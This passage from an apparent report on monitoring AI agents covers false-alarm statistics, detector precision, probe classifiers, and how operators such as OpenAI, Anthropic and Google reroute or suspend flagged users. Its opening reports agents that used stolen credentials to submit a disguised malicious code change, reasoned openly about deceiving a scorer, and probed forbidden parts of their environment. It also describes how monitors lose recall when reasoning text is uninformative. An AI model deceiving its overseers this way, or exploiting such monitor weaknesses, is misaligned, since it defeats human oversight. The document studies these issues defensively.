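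GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries also tended to adopt the agent's point of view. When an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of reader because it had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

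### Written reasoning as a signal

Many of these findings depend on the agents' written reasoning. The agents openly discussed at length how to deceive the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found that they showed little interest in hiding this reasoning. OpenAI used the same kind of text to review past training and found that one of the models behind the incident had probed forbidden parts of its environment more often as training went on.

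Reasoning text can help distinguish between different causes of the same actions. If the shop's agent had written "the forum post says I need the address file" before step 4, the operator would suspect a planted instruction. If it had written "real addresses would make a better test", the operator would tighten its permissions. But an agent may write neither, and the absence of such text is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

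A model's written reasoning can become a less reliable warning sign if developers reward or punish the model for what it writes there, because the model might learn to produce harmless-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. OpenAI has a policy against this but did it by accident with several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear decline in how well a reader can recognise misconduct from the reasoning (monitorability). It could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough training of this kind would make the reasoning less informative.

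In September 2026, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its newest model had become less monitorable. Operators therefore can't safely assume that a monitor will have the same recall on this model as on earlier ones. An operator can estimate how much its monitor depends on the reasoning text by testing it on the same planted cases with and without that text. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 cases with the reasoning and 60 without it, recall could fall from 90% to 60% on a model whose reasoning contains no warning signs. The monitor would then have to rely on the commands, files, permissions and destinations in the log.

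## Why rare events produce many false alarms

Most of the sessions a monitor flags are innocent, because innocent sessions vastly outnumber bad ones and the monitor wrongly flags a small share of them. If the monitor's recall falls from 90% to 60%, it misses more attacks, but the people who review its flags may barely notice because most of what they read is still false alarms.

### From recall to precision

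Bayes' rule converts the chance that a bad session gets a flag into the chance that a flagged session is bad. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. A session is both bad and flagged with probability br, and both innocent and flagged with probability (1 − b)f. Precision is the first of these as a share of all flags:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a service has a million sessions a month, of which 100 are bad, and its monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

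| | Truly bad | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,079 flagged sessions, 80 are bad. That is a precision of about 0.8%, so reviewers read about 126 flagged sessions for each bad one they find. For true and false flags to be equally common, the detector would have to flag only 80 of the 999,900 normal sessions, a false-positive rate of about 0.008%.

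Better recall hardly helps. If the monitor caught all 100 bad sessions, its precision would still be only 1.0%. Halving the false-positive rate would nearly double precision, to 1.6%. The same rule in terms of odds shows why:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (r / f)

Here the odds before the flag are 1 to 9,999. The flag is strong evidence, multiplying the odds by 80, but it only raises them to about 1 to 125.

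In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. His example is an office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log entries a day. Two break-ins a day affect ten entries each, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000. Even if a detector caught every break-in, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be right. Several detectors with published results at the time had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

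Axelsson found no computer security experiments on how people respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false. At a precision of 0.8%, a reviewer has to dismiss about 125 innocent sessions for each bad one, and may well dismiss the bad one too.

### When nobody knows the base rate

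Operators rarely know how many of their sessions are bad. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends calculating precision over a plausible range of base rates. For the monitor above, a million sessions would give these results:

| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 64,000 | 9,200 | 87% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
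| 0.01% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

The first row is the base rate in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen. The figure comes from the share of malicious queries among users, which the paper describes as only a proxy for how often models misbehave. If the true rate were 0.1%, most flags from a monitor that looked reliable at a base rate of 8% would be false alarms.

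Very low false-positive rates are possible. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents raised moderate-severity alerts so rarely that its false-positive rate at that level can't have been much above 0.003%, though its recall is unknown.

### How errors add up over a session

A monitor that checks every turn has a new chance to make a mistake each time. If it wrongly flags a turn with probability e, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n turns is

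1 − (1 − e)^n

For an error rate of 0.1% per turn, this gives:

| Turns | Chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

A user with twenty 50-turn sessions a month reaches the last row. An operator that restricts accounts after one flag will therefore restrict its heaviest users first, even if they behave exactly like everyone else.

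In practice, a monitor's errors cluster on particular people and subjects. This affects who gets false flags more than how many sessions have one. Suppose the monitor errs on 1% of turns for one user in ten and never for anyone else, so its average error rate is 0.1%. If the errors were spread evenly across users, 4.9% of 50-turn sessions would have a false flag. With the errors concentrated, the share is 4.0%, but for the affected users it is 40%.

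The problem also appears within a single long prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations and score each token. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Three of them combined their token scores in different ways:

| Score for the whole prompt | Short innocent prompts flagged | Very long innocent prompts flagged | Attacks missed in very long prompts |
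|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The very long innocent prompts had more than 900,000 tokens on average, so the first probe had many chances to score one token as alarming. Averaging the scores over the whole prompt removed those false alarms but diluted the signal from attacks until it almost disappeared. Averaging over short stretches worked much better because a single stray score no longer triggered a flag. Length may not explain all of the difference, since the three probes differ in other ways and the long prompts contained whole code repositories.

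Monitors for agents can flag many innocent sessions if one suspicious step is enough to flag a session, because every step is another chance for error. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to judge at each step whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) ran it with a version of Llama 3.3, and it flagged 22.1% of the innocent sessions in one collection. If the errors were independent, an error rate of 2.5% per step would produce about that rate of false alarms in ten-step sessions.

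AlignmentCheck also flags any step for which the language model gives no usable answer. When Abbasi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge on a second collection, it refused 174 times. Excluding those refusals lowered the false-positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

Per-session calibration limits the false alarms that accumulate over a session's turns. The operator takes sessions it knows to be innocent, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold so that only 1% of these sessions exceed it. For 50-turn sessions with independent errors, this means a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per turn. A single threshold would still flag long sessions more often than short ones, so the operator can repeat the calculation for groups of sessions of similar length. Longer sessions then get a higher threshold, which reduces recall for attacks that take many turns.

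### What a false alarm costs

How sure an operator needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that a session is bad, C_fp the cost of a false alarm and C_fn the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_fp, while doing nothing has an expected cost of pC_fn. Acting is therefore better when

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

This assumes that acting on a bad session has no cost of its own. The cost of a miss is the harm that the action would have prevented, so it differs between a warning and a ban. In this invented example, one unit is the annoyance of an unnecessary warning:

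| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Harm prevented in a bad session | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Ban | 2,000 | 1,000 | 67% |

A flag with a precision of 0.8% doesn't justify even a warning, and one with a precision of 50% justifies a warning but not a ban. The option of warning raises the precision needed for a ban to about 69%, because a ban must then be better than a warning as well as better than doing nothing.

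*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* notes that in fraud detection, more false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm triggers a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector of AI agents that falsely report success. When set to flag 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false reports with a precision of 50%. According to the paper, this is good enough for choosing which runs people should check, but not for acting without human review.

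The cost rule requires a probability for each session, but a monitor's score is often not one. Suppose a monitor was trained on equal numbers of bad and innocent sessions, and a score of 0.9 correctly meant odds of 9 to 1 that a session in that collection was bad. If 1 in 10,000 sessions is bad in actual use, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.09%. An operator who read the score as a 90% chance that the session was bad would overestimate the probability by a factor of 1,000.

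Even a mild intervention can require a monitor with high precision. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examined the effect of inserting a marker of uncertainty into a model's reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the marker disrupted 13.0% of sound derivations in one mode and 22.8% in another. A monitor would need a precision of at least 56.0% in the first mode and 58.9% in the second for its markers to do more good than harm. The required precision is only slightly higher in the second mode, despite the many more disruptions, presumably because that mode also corrected more real errors.

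To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to the share of attacks missed, and 2 to the false-positive rate on innocent questions about security. Because these weights apply to rates, they reflect both how common each case is and how bad each error is. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, weighting false positives ten times as heavily as misses suits an operator who thinks one miss is about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm.

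An earlier version gave misses a weight of only 1. With those weights, the researchers' preferred type of probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary prompts, compared with 0.7% under the final weights, but it missed 16.71% of short attacks, compared with 8.58%. Because security questions have a low weight, the probe with the final weights wrongly flagged 6.71% of short innocent security questions, almost ten times its rate on ordinary prompts. Many of the false alarms therefore affect people who work in security.

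### A cheap check before a costly one

Two-stage screening can reduce false alarms without a careful check of every session. A cheap first check passes on anything faintly suspicious, and a costlier second check decides. Suppose the first check passes on 95% of bad sessions and 5% of innocent ones, and the second flags 85% of the bad sessions it receives and 0.5% of the innocent ones:

| | Bad sessions | Innocent sessions | Share that are bad |
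|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first check | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| After the second check | 81 | 250 | 24% |

Precision is 30 times as high as in the original example, and recall is about the same. If the second check costs 100 times as much per session as the first, the two checks together cost about 6% as much as running the second check on every session.

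The 0.5% figure may be too low, because the innocent sessions that reach the second check already looked suspicious. The check will probably make more mistakes on them than on average traffic. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them, there would be 2,500 false flags and precision would fall to 3%. An operator should therefore measure the second check's error rate on sessions that the first check has flagged. The second check also can't recover the five bad sessions that the first missed.

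*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes such a system for Claude. The first stage is a probe that reuses activations Claude has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. The second stage is a separate language model, and the final score is a weighted average of the scores from both stages. The system uses about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier design that had a language model check everything.

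In its trial on live traffic, the system sent 55,000 exchanges per million to a second check and refused 500. A previous generation of classifiers refused 3,800 per million. The 500 include correct refusals as well as mistakes, so the refusal rate of 0.05% is not a false-positive rate. If 100 exchanges per million were bad and the system caught them all, 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes and precision would be 20%. If 500 or more were bad, every refusal could be correct. The paper doesn't report how many were bad.

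The Gemini version uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores by itself, and it sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues report separate error rates for the two components:

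| Test set | Probe alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short innocent security questions, wrongly flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Innocent multi-turn security conversations, wrongly flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |

The ordinary prompts include samples of real user traffic, but the results come from tests rather than the live product. If 1 in 10,000 prompts were an attack, the rates for ordinary prompts and short attacks would mean that about 1.3% of the prompts flagged by the probe were attacks, and about 3% of those flagged by Flash, so neither could sensibly refuse requests alone. Google has put probes of this kind into live versions of Gemini, but the paper doesn't give their refusal rate.

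### Why benchmark precision doesn't carry over

Attacks usually make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In test sets that contained both normal and anomalous sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the sessions, and none of the evaluations varied this share.

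One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. On the test set, where half the sessions were attacks, its precision, the share of flagged sessions that were attacks, was about 80%. At the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would fall to 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks, and to 0.4% if 0.1% were.

Precision also depends on how closely innocent sessions resemble attacks. The same detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of innocent sessions designed to resemble attacks. With attacks making up 2% of sessions, its precision would be 11.7% if all the innocent sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them resembled attacks. The detector could therefore perform very differently on a bank's assistant and a security company's assistant, even with the same share of attackers.

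*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests citation-checking tools, argues that a benchmark can still show which tool is best. At a base rate of 2%, about 24 of every 25 citations that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. But recall and false-positive rates don't depend on the base rate, so the tools' ranking stays the same.

That holds only if nothing else changes. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some of the agents' tools to simulate new software. Once about half the tool calls were to unfamiliar tools, the more elaborate detectors lost their advantage over a simple one that ignored tool names, and with even fewer familiar tools they did worse. With no familiar tools, the false-positive rate of the detector described above rose from 19.2% to 65.7%.

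Detectors trained on one benchmark also did no better than chance on another, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, apparently because they had learned patterns from how the test data were made. In the second benchmark, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the innocent sessions. A detector that only looked for those phrases would score very well there but could miss any attack worded differently.

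Abbasi and colleagues did not train AlignmentCheck on either benchmark, and it had an AUROC of 0.930 on the second. But with Llama 3.3, only 9.6% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks if 2% of all sessions were attacks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of innocent sessions in one benchmark and 31.3% in the other.

Thresholds chosen on one dataset also work poorly on others. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set thresholds at which detectors caught 90% of a benchmark's attacks, then applied them to about 1,000 ordinary chats. One detector wrongly flagged 11.6% of the chats using the threshold from one version of the benchmark and 20.0% using the threshold from another. Two other detectors flagged none. Refusal rates can also fall below the target. Anthropic set two of its earlier classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and on live traffic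 they refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

A detector that flags no innocent sessions in testing can also produce many false alarms in use. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 825 innocent sessions, but they calculate that its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, a service with a million sessions would have about 4,000 false flags.

### When two signals share a cause

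Requiring two signals to agree can reduce false alarms. Suppose the operator in the original example adds a second signal that also has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and flags a session only if both fire. If the signals' errors are independent, the pair catches 64 bad sessions and wrongly flags 100 others, so precision rises from 0.8% to 39%.

Now suppose both signals react to security vocabulary, so the second fires on half of the innocent sessions that the first flags and on 90% of the bad sessions that the first catches. The pair then catches 72 bad sessions and wrongly flags about 5,000 innocent ones, for a precision of 1.4%. The operator can find out which case applies by measuring how often the second signal fires on innocent sessions that the first flagged and comparing that with its overall rate of 1%.

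Flagging a session when either signal fires tends to lower precision. If their errors were independent, the two signals in the example would catch 96 bad sessions and produce about 19,900 false flags, a precision of 0.5%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that a more sophisticated way of combining detectors can have the same problem. It compared an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector that it tested separately. With 1% fake images, precision was 57% for the single detector and 13% for the ensemble, whose false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. The published figures imply that the ensemble caught only about 6% more fakes.

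Combining signals helps when they make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared pairs of classifiers, all set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Two language models did only modestly better together than alone. A language model paired with a probe improved much more, and their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated. The probe and the language models had learned from the same data, so the gain probably came from the probe's access to Claude's activations. An operator looking for a second signal may therefore do better with a different kind of record, such as network logs, than with another program that reads the same text.

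### Looking for misses among unflagged sessions

The monitor missed 20 bad sessions among the 989,921 it didn't flag, so an unflagged session has a 99.998% probability of being innocent. That is only slightly higher than the 99.99% accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything.

To estimate recall, the operator can review a random sample of unflagged sessions and scale up the result:

estimated misses = unflagged sessions × (bad sessions found / sessions reviewed)

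Estimating recall from a random sample of unflagged sessions works reasonably well when bad sessions are fairly common. With a base rate of 1%, the monitor would catch 8,000 bad sessions and leave 2,000 among the roughly 982,000 unflagged sessions. A random sample of 5,000 unflagged sessions would contain about ten bad ones. Finding ten would put recall at about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 69% to 89%.

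With a base rate of 0.01%, the same method barely works. A sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions has only a 2% chance of containing any of the 20 misses. If reviewers find no bad sessions in a sample of n, the share of bad ones could be as high as about 3/n, because with a larger share they would have found one at least 95% of the time. For a sample of 1,000, there could be up to 2,970 missed sessions, so recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. The operator would need to review about 138,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

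Reviewing more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold is more efficient, because misses are probably more common there. If 20,000 sessions fall in this band and reviewers find two bad ones in a random sample of 2,000, the operator can estimate that the band contains 20 misses. The operator still needs a random sample of the low-scoring sessions, since an unfamiliar kind of attack may score close to zero, and must estimate the misses in each group separately. Applying the band's rate to all unflagged sessions would give an estimate of about 990 misses instead of 20.

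Reviewers make mistakes too, and because bad sessions are rare, even a low error rate can distort the estimate. A reviewer who wrongly labels one in 1,000 normal sessions as bad will report about one false miss in a sample of 1,000, which scales up to about 990 missed sessions that don't exist. Each apparent miss therefore needs a second, independent review before it enters the estimate.

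## What operators do after a session is flagged

Suppose the shop's monitor flags the customer who asked about her mother's parcel. The shop could do anything from adding a note to its log to closing her account. Most flagged sessions are innocent, so the harm from a false alarm depends largely on which response the shop picks and whether it can undo that response.

### Seven responses

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | How easily the operator can reverse it |
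|---|---|---|
| Log only | None at first, though the flag may count against her later | Easily, by deleting the flag |
| Ask for clarification | A minute of her time and perhaps some embarrassment | Nothing to reverse once she has answered |
| Slow or limit requests | Waiting, or a script that stops working | Easily, though the lost time is gone |
| Fallback routing | Worse answers, possibly without her knowledge | Easily for new requests, but she may already have used the worse answers |
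| Refusal | No answer to one request | Easily, by answering the next attempt |
| Human review | A stranger reads her conversation | Not at all |
| Suspension | All her work with the system stops | Access can return if the operator kept her data, but missed deadlines can't |

The order of severity is only approximate. Human review doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but it is the hardest response to undo. Fallback routing still gives the user an answer, but it can be worse than refusal if the user isn't told about the substitution, because they may rely on that answer instead of looking elsewhere.

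Asking for clarification works best if the operator can check the reply. For example, a shop can ask for an order's verification code, which a daughter who placed the order should have and a stranger should not. A security tester who says she has permission to attack a system has no such code, and a criminal could make the same claim.

An operator can refuse one of an AI agent's actions and let the rest of the task continue. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, describes an automatic reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The reviewer approves low-risk actions, asks the developer about high-risk ones, and denies those in between, giving a reason. Vaughan cites a report from OpenAI's alignment team that the agent finds a safer alternative by itself after more than half of denials. Such a refusal often does little more than delay the user briefly.

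### How OpenAI responds to suspected cyber misuse

OpenAI uses most of these responses with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The company did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

Flagged sessions are difficult to judge because defenders and attackers ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) calls such requests dual-use and gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone who wants to break in.

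OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the following process:

1. A fast classifier checks whether a prompt or answer concerns cybersecurity at all. OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 90% of such content.
2. A second model reads what the classifier passes on and sorts it into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use or harmful action.
3. OpenAI sends some of the high-risk traffic to a less capable model.
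4. Flagged sessions go through further automated analysis, and people review certain high-risk cases.
5. OpenAI adds up the risk for each account over time. Depending on the product and the circumstances, it may warn the user, restrict access to advanced cyber abilities, or suspend or ban the account.

OpenAI tested the second model on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The model caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged (recall), and 37.1% of its flags on prompts were correct (precision). On the assistant's answers, recall was 88.8% and precision was 24.1%. Precision may differ in live traffic, where most requests are easier to classify but harmful ones are rarer. OpenAI says it accepted low precision to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible.

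At that precision, most people banned after a single flag would be innocent, so OpenAI has good reason to add up flags and investigate before banning anyone. Acting against accounts can also improve safety, because if the second model misses one request, the account's later requests may still reveal the misuse. In one exercise, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful exchanges that the second model failed to block, and experts confirmed 132.

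But adding up flags also singles out security engineers, whose ordinary work triggers the monitor every day. OpenAI expects this and calls account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained". Suppose a programmer sends 300 requests a day, three of which look suspicious. Sending only those three to a weaker model affects 1% of her requests. Restricting her account for a week affects all 2,100 of them, and restricting her company of 50 such programmers for a week affects 105,000.

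### Proving identity to regain access

Users whose accounts OpenAI had restricted could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that verification required government identification and a selfie video. This is a lot to ask of someone who has done nothing wrong, and restoring their access doesn't undo the face scan.

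Verification confirms a user's identity but not their intentions. It helps mainly by making bans harder to escape and giving people a reason to behave. OpenAI still monitors verified users and can remove them from the programme. It also concedes that a malicious user might pass the check, or that a banned user might return under a new identity.

### The February 2026 rerouting

OpenAI disclosed on the day of the model's release that it would route some high-risk traffic to a weaker model, but at first it didn't notify users in its products when it rerouted their traffic.

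*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, describes how a subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan noticed on 12 February that Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logs, which showed that a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 had answered. The slowness alone would have been poor evidence of this, because one user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor even when it was working normally.

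The subscriber did not describe the work Codex was doing, so an outsider can't tell whether the monitor made a mistake. In the forum thread, one user blamed false cybersecurity triggers and also suspected OpenAI of secretly testing different models on its customers. Silent rerouting encourages such theories because users can't distinguish it from an experiment or a fault.

In another Hacker News thread, which usefulposter started, a commenter reported second-hand that a bug had wrongly flagged some users and appeared to have been fixed. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* gives a more general explanation, that the company's detection systems may mistake legitimate work, or work unrelated to cybersecurity, for suspicious activity. The difference matters because an imperfect classifier would keep making mistakes after a single bug was fixed. The subscriber later reported that the rerouting had returned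 despite a completed identity check, which fits either explanation.

OpenAI expected rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic but did not say how many people it had wrongly rerouted. Another commenter in usefulposter's thread called it stealing to charge for one model and provide a worse one. OpenAI added a notice to a test version of its command-line program and promised the same for its other products within days. It also asked users to report mistakes and planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

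### Later changes to rerouting

By June 2026, OpenAI had changed the procedure for GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's help page, a user whose request needs a further safety check sees a message saying so. The user may have to wait for the more capable model, or can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. OpenAI says that this control will not switch models without telling the user, and that a notice does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

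OpenAI still applies some measures to whole accounts. If an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run the extra checks on everything it sends to two of the GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. New risky activity extends the period, so a security engineer who keeps doing her job may stay under extra checks for a long time. A thumbs-down on a response helps OpenAI improve the system but doesn't lift the checks.

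When OpenAI withholds content, it also advises users to retry allowed requests with a narrower scope and only the necessary context. This is sensible advice, but following it leaves a refusal and then a reworded request in the log, which is one sign of an override attempt. An operator that gives such advice should not count the first rewording against the user.

Anthropic faced similar objections in June, after quietly downgrading certain requests sent to Claude Fable 5. Two days after releasing the model, it said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users...*, 2026).

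According to Vaughan, OpenAI's rollback on 13 July reversed a faulty change to the policy, request format and tool behaviour of the automatic reviewer of Codex's actions. The rollback did not change how OpenAI reroutes users, which is a separate safeguard. It shows that an update can break a safeguard as well as a model, so a sudden rise in refusals is a reason to check the safeguard's version too.

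By late November 2026, OpenAI had separate rules for businesses that use its most cyber-capable models through the API, the interface for other companies' software. Under *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can temporarily withdraw access when suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold, and the software then receives an error code that names the cyber policy. If the business passes on an identifier for each user, OpenAI may withdraw access for only that user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access, and OpenAI doesn't mention review or warnings in that case. OpenAI says the restriction lasts seven days and tells businesses that need access sooner to contact its support staff.

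A shop whose assistant ran on one of these models could therefore lose the assistant for every customer because of one person's questions. At least for the API, the February plan to move mostly to checks on individual requests had not replaced measures against whole accounts.

### Belo's lost accounts

On 18 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a Latin American financial services company. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained publicly that the company had received no explanation and could appeal only through a Google form. Mint reports that staff lost access to their conversation histories and to the connections they had built between Claude and other software. Belo also had access to Google's Gemini, but switching would have meant working without those histories and connections.

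Anthropic restored access more than 15 hours after Molina's first post. In its email, it apologised for the inconvenience and said it had investigated the appeal. Molina concluded that the suspension was apparently a false positive. Neither he nor the published messages identify the signals that led to it.

Financial Express' *Claude ‘takes down’ fintech startup as Anthropic suspends over 60 accounts* reproduces the original notice, in which Anthropic wrote that automated systems had detected many signals of policy violations and that its team had reviewed those signals before revoking access. If so, people checked the decision and still got it wrong. They may have seen only the signals and not the conversations behind them, in which case they mostly confirmed that the monitor had flagged something. Or they may have lacked context that Belo could have supplied in a few minutes.

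It is also unclear why Anthropic corrected the mistake. Tom's Hardware notes that it may have restored the accounts on its own initiative or because of the bad publicity, and that other users claimed to have submitted the same form for months without success. In an anonymous post, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, described a similar suspension of about 70 people. According to the post, each person received an email that looked like an individual ban, and even the company's administrators had no warning. Nobody appears to have verified the post, and comments from angry users can't establish how often Anthropic makes such mistakes. But they raise a fair question about what happens to people whose complaints don't attract attention.

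### Google's mistaken suspension

On 30 November 2026, Google said that it had suspended a developer's Google account by mistake and that the suspension had nothing to do with AI use. It said its automated systems, which look for signs that someone has hijacked or abused an account, had misjudged this one. Other users had suspected that the developer lost access because of his use of Gemini or of Antigravity, Google's programming tool. NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account* reproduces Google's statement.

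The developer agreed with this explanation. According to ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026), he said the account had been inactive for some time and that activating a gift linked to a trial had apparently triggered fraud detection. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed that account-security signals had caused the lockout. The case is therefore poor evidence that Google's AI monitors are inaccurate.

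TechRadar's *'I'm not risking my Gmail account'* reports that several developers said they had lost accounts after experimenting with Google's AI tools, often by connecting a Gemini subscription to another company's software. People feared losing decades of email and photographs over one mistake. Google said that its standard approach to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity is to warn the user and then disable only that service. Varun Mohan, a Google engineer, said the company had revised Antigravity's terms so that a violation would no longer get the full account suspended, which suggests that the earlier terms had allowed it. NDTV Profit notes that Google's general policy on AI misuse still allows the company to restrict a whole Google account in certain circumstances after repeated violations.

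The remedy also depends on whether the operator suspects a security problem or misuse. If Google suspects that a thief has taken over an account, a code sent to the owner's phone can resolve this in seconds, and Google began expanding that option the next day. A code can't show whether the real owner has misused Gemini, so someone has to examine what he did, which takes longer and involves his private data. Google also said that it doesn't delete emails, photos or files while an account is locked, so the owner can recover them if the lockout was a mistake.

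### Notice, reasons and appeal

Operators' main argument for explaining little is that detailed explanations help attackers. OpenAI left some details out of its public system card for this reason. A notice can also alert the members of a coordinated campaign before the operator has found all their accounts. The main argument for acting quickly is that delay lets harm continue. During the Hugging Face incident, agents kept reading OpenAI's secrets for hours after the alert.

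Affected users ask to be notified, told the reason, and given a working appeal. Belo's staff didn't know which rule they had supposedly broken, so they couldn't correct a misunderstanding or change what they were doing. TechRadar describes Google's appeals as largely automated and says users weren't told what they had done wrong.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The need for speed can justify suspending an account before a hearing, but not delaying the hearing afterwards. Secrecy is much easier to justify for thresholds and detection methods than for the general subject of a violation, because an attacker already knows he was attacking something, while an innocent user may not know what looked wrong. OpenAI's notices refer to possible cybersecurity or biological risk, so at least one large operator considers it safe to name the subject. A suspension notice could also give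 the dates of the activity, the accounts affected and the time by which a person will answer an appeal. Even this would sometimes warn a dangerous group too early, but a fixed limit on how long the operator may withhold the reasons would keep such secrecy exceptional.

Successful appeals can be a misleading measure of an operator's mistakes. Suppose an operator suspends 1,000 accounts, 200 of them wrongly. Only 50 of the innocent users appeal, and reviewers restore 40 of their accounts. The operator has reversed 4% of its suspensions, although 20% were wrong. A slow or discouraging appeal form lowers the reversal rate without making the suspensions more accurate. The operator would get a more accurate estimate by having people who don't know the original decisions review a random sample of all suspensions.

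### Who reads the conversations

To correct a false alarm, someone may have to read a private conversation. The service described in the previous section handles a million sessions a month, which produce 80 true flags and 9,999 false ones. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, the work takes about 1,680 hours a month, or 21 hours for each bad session found. Reviewers would also read almost 10,000 innocent conversations, some of them about illnesses, divorces or trade secrets.

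False alarms therefore harm both privacy and safety. OpenAI warns that they increase the volume of review and can delay the detection of malicious users. An automated second check reduces both problems. With the two-stage screening in the previous section, people would read 331 sessions, in about 55 hours, instead of 10,079. OpenAI similarly analyses flagged Codex sessions automatically and sends only certain high-risk cases to people. Microsoft's review of Azure OpenAI customers can also be automated.

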